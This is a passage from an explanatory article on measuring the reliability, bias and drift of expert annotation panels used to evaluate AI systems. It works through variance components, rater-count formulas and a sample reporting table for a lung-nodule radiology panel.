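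To measure repeatability, experts have to judge some cases twice. They should not know which cases are repeats, and the cases should come back in a different order. Metrologists want a short interval between the two judgements so that nothing else changes, but a radiologist may remember a striking scan from the day before. A few weeks is a sensible choice for images, and the report should state the interval used.

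A whole panel can also count as the operator. *Repeatability condition of measurement* (2025), from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, explains that when several people contribute to one measurement, they should be involved in the same way each time. A panel that discusses its cases would therefore need to repeat the discussion, because repeating only the individual readings would not show whether the same five people would reach the same consensus.

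### Splitting the variance

Repeat readings let one estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. *Generalizability theory*, which educational researchers use for exam marking, does this by dividing the total variance into components. In an invented example, three radiologists each measure four lung nodules twice, in millimetres.

| Nodule | Radiologist A | Radiologist B | Radiologist C | Mean |
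|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3, 6.7 | 6.8, 6.2 | 7.8, 8.2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.7, 7.3 | 9.3, 9.7 | 10.3, 9.7 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.9, 10.1 | 11.7, 11.3 | 11.3, 11.7 | 11 |
| 4 | 12.2, 11.8 | 12.2, 12.8 | 14.7, 14.3 | 13 |
| **Mean** | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

The calculation starts with the repeats and works upwards:

- **Occasion.** Half the squared difference between two readings of the same nodule by the same person, averaged over the 12 cells, is 0.10.
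- **Expert-by-case.** A reads 1 mm below the overall mean, so A's average for nodule 1 should be 7 − 1 = 6.0. It is 6.5, which leaves 0.5 unexplained. The squares of these leftovers add up to 2. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives 0.333, and subtracting half the occasion variance gives 0.28.
- **Expert.** The variance of the radiologists' means (9, 10 and 11) is 1. Subtracting 0.333/4 gives 0.92.
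- **Case.** The variance of the nodules' means is 6.67. Subtracting 0.333/3 gives 6.56.

The subtractions are necessary because an average of a few readings still includes some variation from the levels below it. Real differences between nodules account for 83% of the variance, differences between radiologists for 12%, expert-by-case differences for 4% and occasion for 1%. The occasion component here is inconsistency between a radiologist's own readings. The first and second readings differ by only 0.03 mm on average, so nothing suggests a shift that affected everyone. With four nodules, these estimates are very rough, and a real study needs dozens.

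The components show whether a repeat reading or a second radiologist would reduce the error more. A single measurement has an error variance of 0.92 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 1.30. If the same radiologist measures the nodule again and averages the two readings, only the last term halves, and the variance falls to 1.25. If a second radiologist takes the second reading instead, all three terms halve, and the variance falls to 0.65. If the aim is only to rank nodules by size, and the same radiologists measure all of them, the 0.92 term drops out, because a radiologist who measures every nodule 1 mm too large does not change the order.

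A large expert-by-case component is a reason to discuss the disagreements with the experts. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility (the material does not contain the answer), subjectivity and the annotator's identity. All five can produce the same disagreements, but they need different remedies. For example, better training may reduce errors, but it cannot supply information that a scan lacks.

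The variance components of a panel's scores are more informative together than any one of them is alone. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI markers of student writing. The human markers differed more in strictness, but the AI markers had larger interaction components, meaning that their disagreements depended more on the student and the task. With two tasks and two markers, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI.

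### How many experts for a given reliability?

If a single expert's ratings have reliability ρ, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between cases, the average of k experts has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI systems' drawings, solves it for the number of raters. A reliability of 0.75 requires 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up. *PainterBench* estimated ρ from a pilot with 30 drawings and, to be cautious, used the low end of the estimated range, which required 12 raters for creativity. The central estimate implies that about seven would have been enough, but a pilot of that size can easily overestimate ρ.

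In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated AI responses, and the pooled reliability of a single expert was 0.269. Averaging all three raises reliability to 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take nine experts. Adding experts might not bring the expected gain, however, because the disagreements were systematic and came from different clinical frameworks. The average of nine experts would be more stable, but it would still combine incompatible standards.

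### Bias that no variance component contains

If every radiologist in the example had measured every nodule 2 mm too large, all four variance components would stay the same, so a shared bias has to be measured separately.

Welty and colleagues follow metrologists' vocabulary in not giving accuracy a number, but metrologists do put numbers on its components. The 2023 edition of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* divides accuracy into precision and *trueness*, which is how close the average of many results comes to "the true or accepted reference value". ISO explains that it coined "trueness" partly because some doctors and lawyers objected to the word "bias". NIST's *Bias*, an American forensic definition, defines bias as the mean of several measurements minus the known value.

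Seed cases, whose true values are known, can be used to estimate a panel's errors. If a panel measures 20 beads of known diameter in a model chest and its readings average 0.4 mm too small, its estimated bias for such beads is −0.4 mm. For yes-or-no labels, the corresponding figures are the panel's sensitivity and specificity on the seed cases. The seed cases should cover the range that matters. The pair tiger–tiger has a known similarity, but it is at the top of the scale, so it cannot reveal a bias in the middle. Beads are also rounder and sharper than real nodules, so the panel's bias on patients' scans may differ.

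### Strict and lenient experts

When experts choose among ordered grades, the step from one grade to the next may not always mean the same amount of disease. *Many-facet Rasch models* allow for this by placing cases and experts on a common scale of log-odds. For a case with severity B and an expert with strictness C,

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − C − F_k,

where P_k is the probability of grade k and F_k is how hard it is to get from grade k − 1 to grade k. With only two grades and F = 0, a case with B = 1 has an 82% chance of a positive label from a lenient expert with C = −0.5, but only a 50% chance from a strict one with C = 1.

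The model is most useful when each expert sees only some of the cases. A simple average would make a patient look healthier just because two strict experts read the scan. The model can correct for this if the experts' workloads overlap enough to link them all. But it estimates each expert's strictness only relative to the others, so it cannot distinguish a uniformly strict panel from a set of mild cases. It also assumes that each expert is equally strict with every case. A radiologist who is strict about small nodules and lenient about large ones will not fit the model, and the misfit is worth reporting.

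### Carrying reader variation into a comparison of systems

The same split of the variance can show whether one AI system is really better than another. Researchers in radiology call this *multi-reader multi-case analysis*. Several readers judge the same cases, and the analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger groups. Let D be the difference between two systems' scores on one case, using one reader's label as the reference. With N cases and K readers, the variance of the average difference is

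V_case/N + V_reader/K + V_rest/(NK).

V_case is how much the difference between the two systems varies across cases, V_reader is how much it varies across readers, and V_rest is the remaining variation. The advantage of a paired comparison is that a reader who is equally harsh on both systems adds nothing to V_reader.

Suppose that system A beats system B by 3 percentage points on 500 cases with four readers, and that V_case is 0.05, V_reader 0.0004 and V_rest 0.10. The three terms are then 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.00005, so the standard error is √0.00025, or 1.6 points. The lead is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and having only four readers makes the true threshold higher. An analyst who left out the reader term would get a standard error of 1.2 points and conclude that A is better. Even with unlimited cases, the standard error could not fall below 1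 point with only four readers.

Treating repeated ratings from the same few people as independent can make a p-value far smaller than the number of raters justifies. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored AI and human consultations on the same simulated hearing cases. The AI scored higher in 107 of 115 paired ratings, and the study gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, which treats those ratings as independent. All four raters preferred the AI on average, by 0.64 to 2.34 points, and the lead persisted when the researchers left out any one of them. But if raters in general were equally likely to prefer either side, all four would prefer the AI one time in 16, so the result is convincing for these four raters but less certain for others.

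### More cases or more experts?

A team with money for 2,000 labels could ask one expert to label 2,000 cases or 20 experts to label 100. With the variances from the example of systems A and B, the standard error of the difference is:

| Experts | Cases | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 500 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 2.4 |

The best number of experts is √(2,000 × V_reader / V_case), which is 4 here. If a different set of people labels each case, the reader term shrinks with the total number of labels rather than the number of experts, and one label per case is always best for estimating an average difference.

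Welty and colleagues have used simulations to study the choice between more items and more ratings per item, mostly for subjective tasks such as rating offensive comments. They simulate a model A whose answers follow the same distribution as people's and a model B whose answers have some noise added, then look for the smallest number of ratings that reliably shows A to be better. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that comparing models by their average error on a numerical scale took at least 25 ratings per item, even with 1,000 items. Counting the items on which one model did better than the other worked better with more items and fewer ratings per item.

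*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) did the same for categories. It compared two metrics, accuracy against the most common answer and *total variation*, which measures how much a model's spread of answers differs from people's. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
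|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise this as a need for more than ten raters per item, instead of the usual one to five. That advice is for capturing the range of opinion. They also note that one rating per item was usually best for plain accuracy. One reason is that taking the most common of many answers removes noise from both models, which helps the worse one catch up. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt, that under certain assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons, a large budget is better spent on labelling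 new items than on relabelling old ones.

These numbers do not transfer directly to expert panels. In the simulations, the models also gave many answers per item, whereas a diagnostic system usually gives one. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight comments. Eight items might be enough to detect a difference in a simulation, but a set of eight scans would almost certainly leave out the rare cases where experts and systems make their worst mistakes.

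The early simulations also treated every rating as coming from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used DICES, a dataset by Aroyo and colleagues in which the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they drew one set of raters and used it for every conversation. For toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, keeping each batch's raters together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. Ignoring who gave which label is especially risky for expert panels, because they are small and each member labels many cases. The correct analysis requires a dataset that includes an anonymous identifier for each expert.

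### Drift, new guidelines and AI suggestions

An instrument's readings can change gradually because the instrument itself has changed, which JCGM calls *instrumental drift*, or because the quantity being measured has changed. With human raters, the two are easy to confuse. The similarity rating for Arafat–peace fell from 6.73 in the original WS353 to 1.19 in the re-run, and the standard deviation for Maradona–football rose from 1.13 to 3.56. Welty and colleagues suggest that the second change was likely due to the passage of time. The re-run used different raters years later, when both men were less in the news, so these changes do not show that the original raters had become less reliable.

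A team can detect drift in a panel by mixing a few cases from the first week into every later batch. The cases have not changed, so a steady rise or fall in the answers must come from the experts or their working conditions. These repeats can reveal even a shift that all the experts share.

According to Welty and colleagues, changing the guidelines immediately creates a new instrument. This rule is useful because teams often refine their definitions midway, as the retina specialists did when they discussed photographs of diabetic eyes. The experts can reread a sample of old cases under the new rules and compare the two sets of labels to see which need redoing, rather than throwing away all the earlier labels. Welty and colleagues also warn against adjusting guidelines only to raise agreement. A rule such as "if in doubt, choose benign" makes experts agree more often but hides the doubtful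 cases.

Seeing an AI system's suggestion before answering also changes the conditions experts work under, and their errors may come to match the system's. Suppose experts mislabel 10% of a set of seed cases on their own, and 25% when the system shows them a wrong answer. If the system is wrong on 8% of ordinary cases, its wrong suggestions will add about 1.2 wrong labels per 100 cases (8% of 15 percentage points). Correct suggestions may prevent even more errors, so the labels could still improve overall. But on a yes-or-no question, every added error matches the system's wrong answer, which will then be scored as correct, so these labels are unsuitable for testing that system or anything trained on its output.

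It is safest to have experts record one answer before they see the software's suggestion and another afterwards, and to keep both. Even then, an expert who has used the software every day for a year may have learned to make the same mistakes. The team should therefore record which tools its experts use at work, and include seed cases on which those tools are known to fail.

### A report on five radiologists

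Medical researchers already have a checklist for part of this, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). Its 15 items include the raters' training, the number of repeat readings, the interval between them and what the raters knew about the cases. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, applied it to the slides that Elmore and colleagues later used, and recommended adding a description of the population that the cases came from and the method for setting the reference diagnosis. The panel members also rated the difficulty of each case and their own confidence from 1 to 6. These ratings take little effort to collect and show users which labels to treat with care.

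The report below combines these items with the metrological properties. The panel and all its figures are invented. The panel's variance components are 0.16 for experts, 0.20 for expert-by-case and 0.09 for occasion.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Longest diameter of a lung nodule on a CT scan, in mm |
| Cases | 300 nodules of 4–20 mm, drawn at random from two hospitals' 2025 scans |
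| Experts | Five chest radiologists with 6 to 22 years' experience; two trained at the same hospital |
| Procedure | Independent readings in random order, without patient history; guidelines version 1.2 |
| Principle | The edge of a nodule is visible on the scan; least reliable for nodules with blurred edges |
| Indication | Mean of the five measurements; all individual readings published with expert identifiers |
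| Reference for bias | 20 beads of known diameter in a model chest |
| Bias | −0.4 mm (95% interval −0.5 to −0.3); published values not corrected |
| Individual offsets from the panel mean | −0.5, −0.2, −0.1, +0.3 and +0.5 mm |
| Repeatability, one expert | Standard deviation 0.30 mm (0.28 to 0.33), from 60 nodules reread blind after four weeks |
| Repeatability, whole panel | Standard deviation 0.13 mm |
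| Spread between experts | Standard deviation 0.40 mm (0.24 to 1.15) |
| Reproducibility, another panel of five | Standard deviation about 0.30 mm |
| Resolution | 0.7 mm between two nodules, at 95% confidence |
| Drift | +0.05 mm (−0.02 to +0.12) on 30 nodules reread in week 12 |
| Changes to guidelines | Version 1.2 changed the rule for partly solid nodules in week 4; the panel remeasured all earlier ones |
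| AI exposure | No suggestions shown; three of the five use nodule-detection software at work |
| Not checked | Bias on real nodules; errors shared by all five on blurred edges |

The reproducibility figure is √((0.16 + 0.20 + 0.09)/5). The resolution is 1.96 × √(2 × (0.20 + 0.09)/5). It leaves out the 0.16 because the same five people measured both nodules. The interval for the spread between experts is very wide, since five people provide little information about how radiologists differ in general. The figure for another panel is just as uncertain.

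If the panel's means for two nodules are 7.8 and 8.3 mm, the difference is below the panel's reported resolution, so a system that ranks them in the opposite order should not lose points. If a hospital follows up nodules of 6 mm or more and the panel's mean for one of them is 5.8 mm, that label is below the limit, but correcting for the panel's reported bias gives 6.2 mm, with a 95% range of about 5.7 to 6.7 mm. Because this range includes 6 mm, the panel has not settled whether the patient needs a follow-up scan.
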